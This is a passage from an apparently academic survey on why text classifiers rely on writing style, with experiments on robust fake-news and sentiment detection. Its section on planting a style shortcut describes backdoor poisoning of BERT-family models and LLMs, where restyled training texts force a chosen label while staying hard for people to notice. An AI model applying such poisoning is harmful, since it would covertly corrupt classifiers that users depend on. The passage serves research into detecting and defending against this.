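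*x*₁ = *bz* + *u*₁

*x*₂ = *cz* + *u*₂

*y* = *ax*₁ + *u*₃

Here *a*, *b* and *c* are constants, and each *u* is independent random variation. Politeness predicts *y* in this model because polite reviews tend to come from restaurants with good food, but making a review politer does not change *y*.

A linear regression predicts *y* by multiplying each feature by a weight and adding the results. It chooses the weights that make the average squared error as small as possible. With two features, the weight on style is

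[Var(*x*₁) × Cov(*x*₂, *y*) − Cov(*x*₁, *x*₂) × Cov(*x*₁, *y*)] / [Var(*x*₁) × Var(*x*₂) − Cov(*x*₁, *x*₂)²]

where Var is the variance of a quantity and Cov, the covariance, measures how far two quantities rise and fall together. Swapping *x*₁ and *x*₂ gives the weight on content. The table sets *a*, *b*, *c* and the variances of *z* and every *u* to 1. In the last column, the regression receives the content with added random noise, also of variance 1.

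| | Content measured perfectly | Content measured with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of content | 2 | 3 |
| Variance of style | 2 | 2 |
| Covariance of content and style | 1 | 1 |
| Covariance of content and label | 2 | 2 |
| Covariance of style and label | 1 | 1 |
| Weight on content | (2×2 − 1×1)/(2×2 − 1) = 1 | (2×2 − 1×1)/(3×2 − 1) = 0.6 |
| Weight on style | (2×1 − 1×2)/(2×2 − 1) = 0 | (3×1 − 1×2)/(3×2 − 1) = 0.2 |

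If the regression has the exact content, it gives style (here, politeness) no weight, because style is related to the label only through the content. If the content is noisy, style helps to estimate it, and the weight on style grows with the noise. When the noise has variance *v*, the weights are 3/(3 + 2*v*) for content and *v*/(3 + 2*v*) for style, so they are equal at *v* = 3.

Changing a text's style can flip the classifier's label even when the content stays the same. If the classifier labels a text positive whenever the predicted score is above 0, a mild complaint with a measured content of −0.5 and a style of 0 scores 0.6 × (−0.5) = −0.3 and is labeled negative. Making it politer by 2 units, or 1.4 standard deviations, adds 0.2 × 2 = 0.4, which raises the score to +0.1 and flips the label, although the facts about the food are the same. A harsh complaint with a content of −2 and the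 same style scores −1.2, and its politeness would have to rise by more than 6 units, over four standard deviations, to flip the label. According to this model, restyling should mostly flip texts with mild content, which are also the texts people find hardest to label.

Using style helps as long as the texts keep coming from the same source. The best prediction from noisy content alone has an average squared error of 1.67, and adding style reduces this to 1.60. If the classifier is then used in a city where politer customers go to worse restaurants, so that *c* is −1, the error with style rises to 1.92, while the error without it stays at 1.67. In this example, the loss from relying on style is nearly four times the gain, and an ordinary test set would show only the gain.

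### When the opinion comes before the text

In this model, the text causes the label, which suits labels given by readers. But a star rating records the customer's opinion, which comes before the text. Kaushik and colleagues therefore also analyse a version in which the label causes the content. In that version, the customer's opinion *y* shapes what the review says, another trait of the customer shapes its style, and *z* links the opinion to the trait.

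In this version, the regression gives style some weight even if it receives the content exactly, because a review reveals its writer's opinion only imperfectly. A disappointed customer might describe only the view, and the tone could then be the best remaining clue. With every coefficient and variance equal to 1, the weights are 0.625 on content and 0.125 on style. Adding noise of variance 1 to the content changes them to 0.45 and 0.18.

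A classifier that understood the content perfectly would not need style to predict labels supplied by readers, but it would still use style to predict star ratings wherever writers' habits are linked to their opinions. An automatic rewrite breaks this link because it changes the tone without changing what the customer thought.

Editing reviews by hand to reverse their sentiment also breaks the link in both versions. The style that the edits leave unchanged then occurs equally often with each label, as the word "horror" does, so its covariance with the label and its weight are both zero, however noisy the content is.

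### Replacing words with noise

Researchers can test the model's prediction on real text. Noise in the content should make a classifier rely more on accidental cues, and so do worse on texts from elsewhere, where those cues may not hold. Noise in the accidental cues should make it rely on them less, and so do better on those texts. In the worked example, adding noise of variance 1 to the style as well as the content lowers the weight on style from 0.2 to 0.125 and raises the weight on content to 0.625.

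To separate the two kinds of word, Kaushik and colleagues used the 1,707 IMDb reviews that crowd workers had edited to reverse the sentiment. They treated the edited words as the content that determines the label, and all other words as potentially accidental. They replaced a growing share of one group or the other with random words, trained classifiers on the altered reviews, and tested them on intact texts. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over five runs. Guessing would score 50% on the Yelp and Amazon reviews.

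| Classifier | Test reviews | No noise | All edited words replaced | All other words replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | IMDb | 87.8 | 76.7 | 78.0 |
| SVM | Yelp | 79.9 | 51.5 | 81.4 |
| SVM | Amazon | 73.2 | 46.5 | 76.9 |
| BERT | IMDb | 87.4 | 69.0 | 71.3 |
| BERT | Yelp | 83.7 | 52.3 | 70.1 |
| BERT | Amazon | 76.2 | 56.1 | 61.8 |

The SVM behaved as the model predicts. Both kinds of noise lowered its accuracy by about ten points on IMDb, but on Yelp one lowered it to chance and the other raised it slightly. When trained without the edited words, the SVM also classified only 17.1% of the sentiment-reversed IMDb reviews correctly, because the remaining words were still associated with the original label.

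BERT's results fit the prediction only partly. Replacing a tenth of the unedited words raised its accuracy on Yelp to 85.4%, but replacing all of them lowered it to 70.1%. One possible reason is that BERT processes words in context, and surrounding an opinion with random words removes that context. The comparison with the edited words is also uneven, because the unedited words make up most of a review. When the researchers replaced only a fifth of the unedited words, BERT still scored 85.3%, compared with 52.3% without the edited words.

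The imbalance was reversed in a second test, on SNLI sentence pairs. The researchers used only pairs in which people had marked at least ten words as relevant to the label, so the marked words often outnumbered the rest. They then tested BERT on MNLI, another collection of sentence pairs. Its accuracy on one part of MNLI fell from 75.6% to 53.3% when noise replaced the marked words and to 70.8% when it replaced the others. In this test, noise in the unmarked words lowered accuracy less but never improved it.

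It seems to matter that people chose the words. The researchers repeated the film review test with words chosen by automatic methods, which estimate how much each word influences a classifier's answer. With one method, BERT scored 82.7% on Yelp after noise replaced all the chosen words and 53.1% after it replaced the rest, the reverse of the pattern with human edits. Part of this difference may be due to how many words each method chose.

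The unedited words include plots, genres and actors' names, so the results concern accidental cues in general, not style alone. It is also unclear how strong those cues are, because the SVM scored 76.7% on IMDb here but at most 60% when Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton deleted the edited passages in their earlier study.

### From two numbers to a language model

Kaushik and colleagues call their analysis speculative and concede that real text doesn't divide neatly into two separate features. The noise is the weakest part of the analogy, because a classifier receives every word of a review exactly as written. The researchers argue that the classifier still represents the content imperfectly, because it learned from limited examples, and that this has an effect similar to noise. That is plausible, but nobody can measure this "noise" in BERT, so their model can't predict how much weight BERT will give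 to politeness.

A regression also gives style the same weight in every text, whereas a language model can treat "thank you" as praise in one review and as sarcasm in another.

Some of the model's qualitative predictions hold for larger models. A weaker link between style and label should reduce reliance on style, and Zhou and colleagues found that it did in most cases when they weakened the links they had planted. The evidence is mixed on whether better language models rely less on style, as they might if they represent content more accurately. When the researchers reversed the link between formality and star ratings, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 barely lost performance, but the F1 score of the newer 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 fell from 0.65 to 0.40. The researchers suggest that improved models may be better at picking up subtle features, including misleading ones.

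The linear model can explain this result. If noise affects both features, removing it from the style feature alone raises the weight on style from 0.125 to 0.2. A language model that improved more at recognising style than at understanding content could therefore rely on style more than its predecessor did. But the linear model can also explain the opposite result, so it can't be used to predict which one will occur.

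### Planting a style shortcut

Researchers rarely know which accidental links exist in ordinary training data, so some have planted a link themselves. Security researchers call this a backdoor attack because someone who supplied the training data could later use the link to control the classifier's answers.

Qi and colleagues used STRAP to rewrite part of the training data in one style, such as that of the Bible, and gave all the rewritten texts the same label regardless of their content. They then trained BERT, ALBERT and DistilBERT on three tasks. Between 90% and 98% of test texts in the chosen style received the planted label, although their original labels were different. Accuracy on ordinary texts was only 0.5 to 3.4 points lower than without the planted link, so testing on ordinary texts would be unlikely to reveal the problem. People might not notice it by reading the data either.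 When they tried to pick out 40 restyled sentences from among 160 normal ones, their F1 score for the restyled ones was 15%.

The better BERT could recognise a style, the more closely it followed the planted link. In a separate check, BERT distinguished biblical rewrites from original film reviews 95% of the time and tweet-style rewrites 78% of the time. After training with a planted link, it gave the planted label to 95% of the biblical texts but only 72% of the tweet-style texts. This agrees with the linear model, in which noise in the style lowers the weight given to it. The researchers had added a training objective that rewarded the classifier for recognising restyled texts, but without it BERT still gave the planted label to 92% of the biblical texts.

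Other researchers have found much the same. In *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attack on NLP Models via Linguistic Style Manipulation*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) report successful backdoor attacks across five model architectures, three tasks and three styles, while the models still performed well on normal texts. *The Ultimate Cookbook for Invisible Poison* (2025) reports success with subtler attributes of style, and Wei, Fan and colleagues (2026) extend the attack to large language models in *Stealthy Backdoor Attacks against LLMs Based on Natural Style Triggers*.

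Qi and colleagues' experiment used false labels, unlike a natural shortcut, in which polite reviews really are more often positive. You, Hammoudeh and Lowd (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Better Adversaries*, came closer to a natural shortcut by adding texts whose content matched their label. They had GPT-3.5 write positive film reviews in biblical style and added about 70 of them to the training data, a rate of 1%. RoBERTa then labelled 92% of negative reviews in that style as positive. The link between style and label was easier to create with texts that an ordinary classifier found difficult, which again fits the linear model, because style gains weight where the content is a poor guide.

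These experiments show that a classifier can learn style as a cue while its ordinary accuracy barely changes. Like the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, they don't show how often this happens by accident. He, Xu and colleagues (2023) found in *Mitigating Backdoor Poisoning Attacks through the Lens of Spurious Correlation* that planted cues are much more strongly linked to their label than ordinary features are, so a filter can use the difference to find suspicious texts.

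### The same failures without the planted link

A classifier can choose the planted label for most restyled texts without having learned the planted link between style and label. *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks* gave the same restyled texts to classifiers trained only on ordinary data, which did not contain the link. These classifiers still chose the planted label for 79% to 91% of the texts, depending on the task, style and model.

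The effect of the link is the difference between the two rates. For BERT on film reviews in biblical style, it is 94.7% − 80.0% = 14.7 points. For hate speech in the same style, it is 90.7% − 89.6% = 1.1 points. The effect is much larger when the planted cue is a grammatical structure. BERT gave the planted label to 94% of news texts with that structure after training with the link, and to 6% after training without it. Classifiers can learn abstract cues, but most of the apparent success with style did not come from the link.

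The study identifies two causes. Some restyled texts were unlike the training data, and an automatic check flagged 21.1% of the film reviews in poetic style for this. Others had changed their meaning, such as a supposedly negative review that read "this is the great work of polanski". The study gives examples of changed meanings but doesn't count them, so it's unclear how much of the 80% the two causes explain. The ordinary classifiers may also have learned a natural link between biblical language and praise.

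The 80% figure is uncertain. You et al. also tested STRAP's biblical style on film reviews, using 1% of the training data to plant the link. Their classifier labelled only 19% of the restyled negative reviews positive, and one without the planted link would presumably have mislabelled no more than that. They used RoBERTa instead of BERT, and they edited the rewrites to match the dataset's unusual spacing and lower-case letters, which they believe earlier researchers had not done. Odd formatting could make any rewrite unfamiliar to a classifier, but the version of BERT that Qi et al. used ignores capital letters, so formatting is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Running both classifiers on the same rewrites would help explain the difference.

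### Three explanations of a failed test

When a classifier gets an original text right and its restyled version wrong, its answer depends on something the rewriting changed. That may be the style, but the failure alone doesn't show that it is. Each of the three main explanations predicts something the others don't.

| Explanation | Observation that would separate it from the others |
|---|---|
| The classifier uses style as a shortcut | The errors disappear after retraining on the same amount of text in each style, with the link between style and label removed |
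| The restyled text is unfamiliar (distribution shift) | Plain paraphrases that are equally unlike the training data cause just as many errors, and classifiers for other tasks, such as topic, also do worse on the restyled texts |
| The rewrite changed the correct label | People who see only the rewrite give it the same label as the classifier |

Checking the labels first makes sense because, if readers agree with the classifier's answer, there is no error to explain. Testing paraphrases comes next because it requires no retraining.

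The direction of a classifier's errors can suggest that it relies on style, but doesn't settle the question. A classifier that has learned to associate politeness with praise should mislabel polite complaints as positive, but so would one that labels all unfamiliar text positive. Rewriting praise in a blunt style helps to tell them apart, because the first classifier would label it negative and the second would still label it positive.

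Retraining can also mislead about why a classifier relies on style. You et al. removed a planted shortcut by adding texts in the same style with a different label and training the classifier again. This is a useful repair, but it doesn't identify the cause, because the added texts both weaken the link between style and label and make the style more familiar. A cleaner experiment would train two classifiers on the same reviews, with half worded politely and half bluntly in each training set, so that both classifiers were trained equally on both styles. In one set, most of the polite reviews would be positive, while in the other, politeness would be equally common among positive and negative reviews. If only the first classifier mislabelled polite complaints, the link between politeness and praise would be the cause.

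## What training on rewritten text changes

Training on rewritten text can test whether a classifier's errors come from a shortcut, meaning reliance on a misleading cue linked to the label. Researchers usually try to break that link by adding rewritten texts to the training data. If the errors then disappear, the classifier was probably relying on the shortcut, provided that neither the extra text nor greater familiarity with rewritten wording can explain the improvement.

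### Human revisions and automatic ones

In the study that introduced the linear model, Kaushik and colleagues trained four classifiers on about 3,400 film reviews, half of them originals and half revisions in which crowdworkers had reversed the sentiment. They then replaced the human revisions with the output of four sentiment transfer systems, including "delete, retrieve and generate" and "tag and generate". As a baseline, they trained the classifiers on 3,400 original reviews. The table shows BERT's accuracy in percent on texts from other sources.

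| Training data | Amazon | Twitter | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originals and human revisions | 83.3 | 82.8 | 86.6 |
| Originals only | 80.0 | 72.6 | 84.3 |
| Originals and automatic reversals (four systems) | 61.8–78.4 | 62.7–79.3 | 77.1–84.7 |

Human revisions beat the automatic ones by 4.9 to 21.5 points on Amazon and 1.9 to 9.5 on Yelp. The automatic reversals mostly made results worse. They gave better results than the same number of original reviews in only 8 of the 48 comparisons Kaushik and colleagues report, and never on Amazon, although the paper says they often did.

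Wrong labels are a likely reason. Howard and colleagues give the example of a review that says a film "unfortunately leaves you a little sad at the end". An automatic system changed "unfortunately" to "luckily", which left the review positive. A classifier that trains on this sentence with a negative label learns to treat mild praise as criticism. The delete, retrieve and generate system, which had a low success rate, gave the lowest accuracy of the four systems in 10 of the 12 combinations of classifier and test set.

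The gain from human revisions over the same number of originals fits the shortcut explanation, because the revisions keep words like "horror" from predicting the label. But the crowd workers' stock words, such as "great" and "best", also signal sentiment in Amazon reviews, so some of the gain may come from clearer examples of sentiment.

### When human revisions don't help

Results on other tasks are less encouraging. Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, found that adding human-edited sentence pairs improved accuracy on other datasets, but no more than adding a similar number of ordinary pairs. The edited pairs sometimes made models worse on deliberately difficult examples. Since workers probably take about as long to edit a pair as to write a new one, the researchers saw no obvious value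 in collecting edited pairs for training, though they still considered them useful for testing.

Joshi and He (2021) argue in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* that training on edited text can teach a classifier to ignore genuine clues the editors left unchanged, just as it teaches the classifier to ignore misleading ones such as "horror". Suppose the first sentence of a pair describes two children eating pizza, and the second says that the two children are eating something. An editor creates a contradiction by changing "eating" to "drinking" in the second sentence. The word "two" now occurs with both labels, so the classifier learns to ignore it and then misses the contradiction when "two" becomes "three". Using their own linear model, Joshi and He show that if the edits cover too little of the genuine evidence, the classifier can perform worse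 than it would have without them.

They tested this by sorting the SNLI edits by type and training RoBERTa on 700 original pairs plus 700 edits of a single type. The baseline was trained on the same number of ordinary pairs. The table shows percent accuracy on three types of edit.

| Training data | Replaced words | Inserted words | Negation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 75.2 | 74.9 | 69.3 |
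| Edits that replace words | 79.7 | 68.6 | 66.0 |
| Edits that insert words | 67.8 | 79.3 | 55.0 |

Training on one type of edit improved performance on that type and worsened it on the other two. Accuracy on MNLI rose when the researchers mixed more types without increasing the amount of data. The advantage over ordinary data disappeared above about 2,000 examples, presumably because new edits mostly repeated the same few patterns. The effect also varied by model. BERT gained half a point on MNLI from the edited data, while the stronger RoBERTa lost nearly four.

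The edits even strengthened one existing shortcut. Negation words such as "not" were already associated with contradictions in SNLI, and the association was stronger in the edited pairs. On MNLI pairs that contain a negation but are not contradictions, accuracy was 55.7% after training on the edited data and 63.3% after training on ordinary data.

None of these experiments used sentiment data. Workers can reverse the sentiment of a film review in many more ways than they can change the label of an SNLI pair, which may be why the revisions were more useful for reviews.

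### Training a detector to give the same answer in every style

With label-preserving rewrites, the classifier should learn to keep its answer. SheepDog, the fake news detector that Wu and colleagues built on RoBERTa, is an example. GPT-3.5 rewrites each training article twice, once in a sober tone ("neutral" or "objective and professional") and once in a lurid one ("sensational" or "emotionally triggering"). Real and fake articles both get both versions, so the tone of a rewrite doesn't predict its label. Training minimises the sum of three terms:

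*L* = *L*_news + *L*_style + *L*_attr

- *L*_news is the ordinary classification loss on the original article. It falls as the detector gives the correct label a higher probability.
- *L*_style measures how far the detector's probabilities for the two rewrites differ from those for the original, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. If the detector gives a fake article a 90% probability of being fake but its sober version only 50%, this term penalises the difference.
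- *L*_attr uses extra labels from GPT-3.5, which states whether each fake article lacks credible sources, contains false information, is biased or conflicts with reputable sources. The detector learns to predict these four labels for the article and both rewrites. For real articles all four are set to "no", so this term also gives the detector information about whether the rewrites are real or fake.

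The table gives F1 scores. The restyled articles imitate CNN and the National Enquirer, as before.

| Test articles | Detector | PolitiFact | GossipCop | LUN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | RoBERTa | 87.4 | 74.1 | 82.1 |
| Ordinary | SheepDog | 88.4 | 75.8 | 93.0 |
| Restyled | RoBERTa | 76.2 | 71.0 | 52.5 |
| Restyled | SheepDog | 81.0 | 74.5 | 85.6 |
| Restyled | SheepDog without *L*_attr | 80.7 | 73.7 | 84.8 |
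| Restyled | SheepDog without rewrites | 76.7 | 71.0 | 53.3 |

Nearly all of the improvement comes from training on the rewrites. On LUN, this removed most of the failure, as expected if RoBERTa had been relying on style there. On PolitiFact, SheepDog still lost seven points on restyled articles, compared with eleven for RoBERTa.

UDA, another detector that Wu and colleagues tested, is a rough control for the effect of rewriting alone. It trains BERT to give the same answer to an article and to a paraphrase made by translating the article into another language and back, with no intended change of style. UDA's improvement over plain BERT was about 60% as large as that of a BERT-based SheepDog on PolitiFact, 15% on GossipCop and 25% on LUN. So familiarity with reworded text explains part of SheepDog's improvement. The control is imperfect because back-translated text usually stays closer to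 the original than GPT-3.5's rewrites do.

Training SheepDog to ignore style did not visibly reduce its performance on ordinary news. This is surprising, since style is real evidence about fake news and the linear model predicts a small loss from ignoring it. LUN's training and test articles come from different publishers, so relying on outlets' styles may mislead a detector even when the articles haven't been rewritten. On PolitiFact and GossipCop, the benefit of extra training text may have hidden a small loss. Comparing SheepDog with a detector trained on the same number of plain GPT-3.5 paraphrases would show whether it did.

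A classifier trained to ignore a cue may lose more accuracy where the cue is more dependable. Kaushik and colleagues note that a link between genre and sentiment in book reviews might still hold for audiobooks, though not for kitchen appliances. A classifier that had stopped using genre would then do worse on audiobooks. Style is most of the evidence that a text is machine-written, so training a detector to ignore it would defeat the detector's purpose.

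### Unfamiliar rewriters and unfamiliar styles

GPT-3.5 wrote both SheepDog's training rewrites and the test articles, so the detector could have learned that model's style. To check, Wu and colleagues used Llama 2 to write the training rewrites instead. SheepDog's scores on the GPT-3.5 test articles barely changed for PolitiFact and GossipCop. For LUN, the score fell from 85.6 to 81.9, still far above RoBERTa's 52.5.

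The choice of training styles mattered more. SheepDog scored about 86 on LUN when "sensational" was the only lurid tone used in training, but about 77 when "emotionally triggering" was the only one. A sensational tone is presumably closer to the National Enquirer's, so some of the protection seems to depend on how similar the training and test styles are.

Tahmasebi and colleagues also ran their sentiment test on SheepDog, which wasn't designed for that kind of change. Its protection partly carried over, as it lost 11.5 points on PolitiFact and 6.4 on GossipCop, while RoBERTa lost 21.5 and 16.1. But on neutral rewrites of GossipCop articles, SheepDog labelled 93% of the real ones fake, and its accuracy was only 52%, compared with 71% for a DeBERTa detector trained on ordinary news. This is hard to explain, since SheepDog's training included neutral versions. The figure comes from a single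 run, which may have gone wrong.

### Searching for harder rewrites

SheepDog uses the same four tones throughout training. Park, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Style Augmentation via Large Language Model for Robust Fake News Detection*, instead search for instructions that confuse the detector at its current stage of training. Their method, AdStyle, repeats these steps for ten rounds:

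1. GPT-3.5 receives earlier rewriting instructions, each with a score for how much it confused the detector, and proposes 30 new ones.
2. It applies each instruction to 30 training articles, and the detector classifies the results.
3. The program selects three instructions that confuse the detector, keep the meaning (as judged by a language model) and differ from one another in their effects.
4. GPT-3.5 rewrites the whole training set with these instructions, and the detector trains on the originals and the rewrites.

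The confusion score is based on AUC, the probability that the detector ranks a random fake article as more likely to be fake than a random real one. The search favours instructions that bring AUC close to 0.5, the value for random guessing. It avoids those that push AUC far below 0.5, because the researchers think such rewrites have probably damaged the content. The instructions soon became stranger than most people would think of, such as one that asked for a "malevolent and apocalyptic tone" with elements of surrealism.

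The table gives AUC on PolitiFact after different kinds of rewriting. Values for the publisher styles are averages over CNN, the New York Times, The Sun and the National Enquirer.

| Rewriting of the test articles | Ordinary training | SheepDog | AdStyle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publisher styles, by GPT-3.5 | 0.855 | 0.901 | 0.940 |
| Publisher styles, by Gemini Pro | 0.831 | 0.890 | 0.912 |
| Summary, no style requested | 0.852 | 0.921 | 0.942 |
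| Instruction to evade detection | 0.888 | 0.930 | 0.946 |

AdStyle's advantage held for a rewriting system and several instructions that it hadn't trained on. On unaltered articles it scored 0.946, slightly above the 0.936 for ordinary training, so again there was no visible loss of performance. It helped most when data were scarce. With a tenth of the PolitiFact training articles, AdStyle scored 0.783 on the restyled test and SheepDog scored 0.653. With all the data, its lead on GossipCop was only half a point (0.872 to 0.867).

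AdStyle depended most on the feedback in the first step. Without it, the average on the publisher styles fell from 0.940 to 0.883. Choosing at random in the third step, instead of selecting carefully, lowered the average only to 0.930.

These results give only limited support to the shortcut explanation. Summaries requested without any particular style hurt the ordinary detector as much as rewrites that imitated a publisher. Summaries also leave out details, but the similar effect suggests that much of the failure came from rewriting in general. Park and colleagues credit AdStyle's success partly to unusual sentence structures, which are about twice as unpredictable to the detector's underlying language model as those in SheepDog's rewrites. This explanation concerns how familiar the text is to the detector rather than whether training breaks a link between style and label.

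*MANTIS* (2026) searches for the hardest rewrite of each article separately. GPT-5-mini writes six versions of each article, varying the style (mainstream or tabloid), the emotion (neutral or intense) and the framing (to inform the public or to attract engagement). At every training step, the program picks the version with the highest loss and trains the detector on it together with the original. It chooses article by article because different changes fool a detector on different articles. On GossipCop, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 misclassified 41 articles only after a change of style, 42 only after a change of emotion and 82 only after a change of framing.

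With three rewrites per article, the attack success rate on GossipCop was 5.1% for MANTIS and 8.6% for SheepDog. On PolitiFact it was 7.5% for MANTIS and 8.6% for SheepDog, a difference of about one article in a test set of 90. Part of MANTIS's lead may come from its larger model, since it builds on the 8-billion-parameter Llama and SheepDog was designed around the much smaller RoBERTa. The test is also easier than an unfamiliar attack because it uses the same rewriter and the same kinds of change as the training.

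### Rewriting the input instead

A tester who can't retrain a classifier can try rewriting its inputs instead. Gupta, Blum and colleagues (2023), in *Don't Retrain, Just Rewrite*, trained a language model called ATINTER to undo adversarial changes before classification. It learned from sentences that TextFooler had altered word by word, paired with the originals. The training data also included unaltered sentences paired with themselves, so that ATINTER would leave ordinary text unchanged.

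This largely worked for ordinary text, with BERT's accuracy on film review sentences falling only from 92.4% to 92.0%. Under a TextFooler attack, its accuracy rose from 4.8% to 24.0% on film reviews and from 18.2% to 73.0% on news topics. The version trained on film reviews and BERT gave RoBERTa similar protection without retraining, and it raised BERT's accuracy under attack on news topics to 30.8%. It did little against BAE, an attack that chooses its replacement words differently.

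Gupta and colleagues tested attacks on words and characters, not changes of style. Restyled text would probably be harder to restore. When an attack replaces a few words, the rest of the sentence helps show what they were, but a complaint rewritten as a tweet could have come from many originals.

Putting every text into one standard style avoids having to recover the original. Tahmasebi and colleagues do this with AdSent, which neutralises the sentiment of each article both in training and before classification. On PolitiFact articles in publisher styles, which were not used in its training, AdSent scored between 84 and 88, and SheepDog between 80 and 82. Both were 90% accurate on the original articles. AdSent also uses the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, and the researchers didn't compare it with the same model trained on unneutralised articles, so it is unknown how much the neutral wording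 contributed.

Rewriting text in a standard style can remove useful evidence as well as shortcuts. In *Improving Formality Style Transfer with Context-Aware Rule Injection*, Yao and Yu (2021) turned tweets into formal English to help BERT and RoBERTa detect irony and judge the strength of emotions. Their system rewrote "my observation skills??? wow, very dumb" as "my observation skills are very bad", which keeps the statement but loses the exasperation.

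To guard against such losses, they gave the classifier the original tweet alongside the formal version. Scores on ordinary tweets rose by 0.2 to 2.6 points across six tasks, while correcting only the spelling and slang changed them by at most half a point in either direction. Keeping the original preserves misleading cues as well as useful ones. A sentiment classifier given both a polite complaint and a neutral version could still be misled by the thanks in the complaint.
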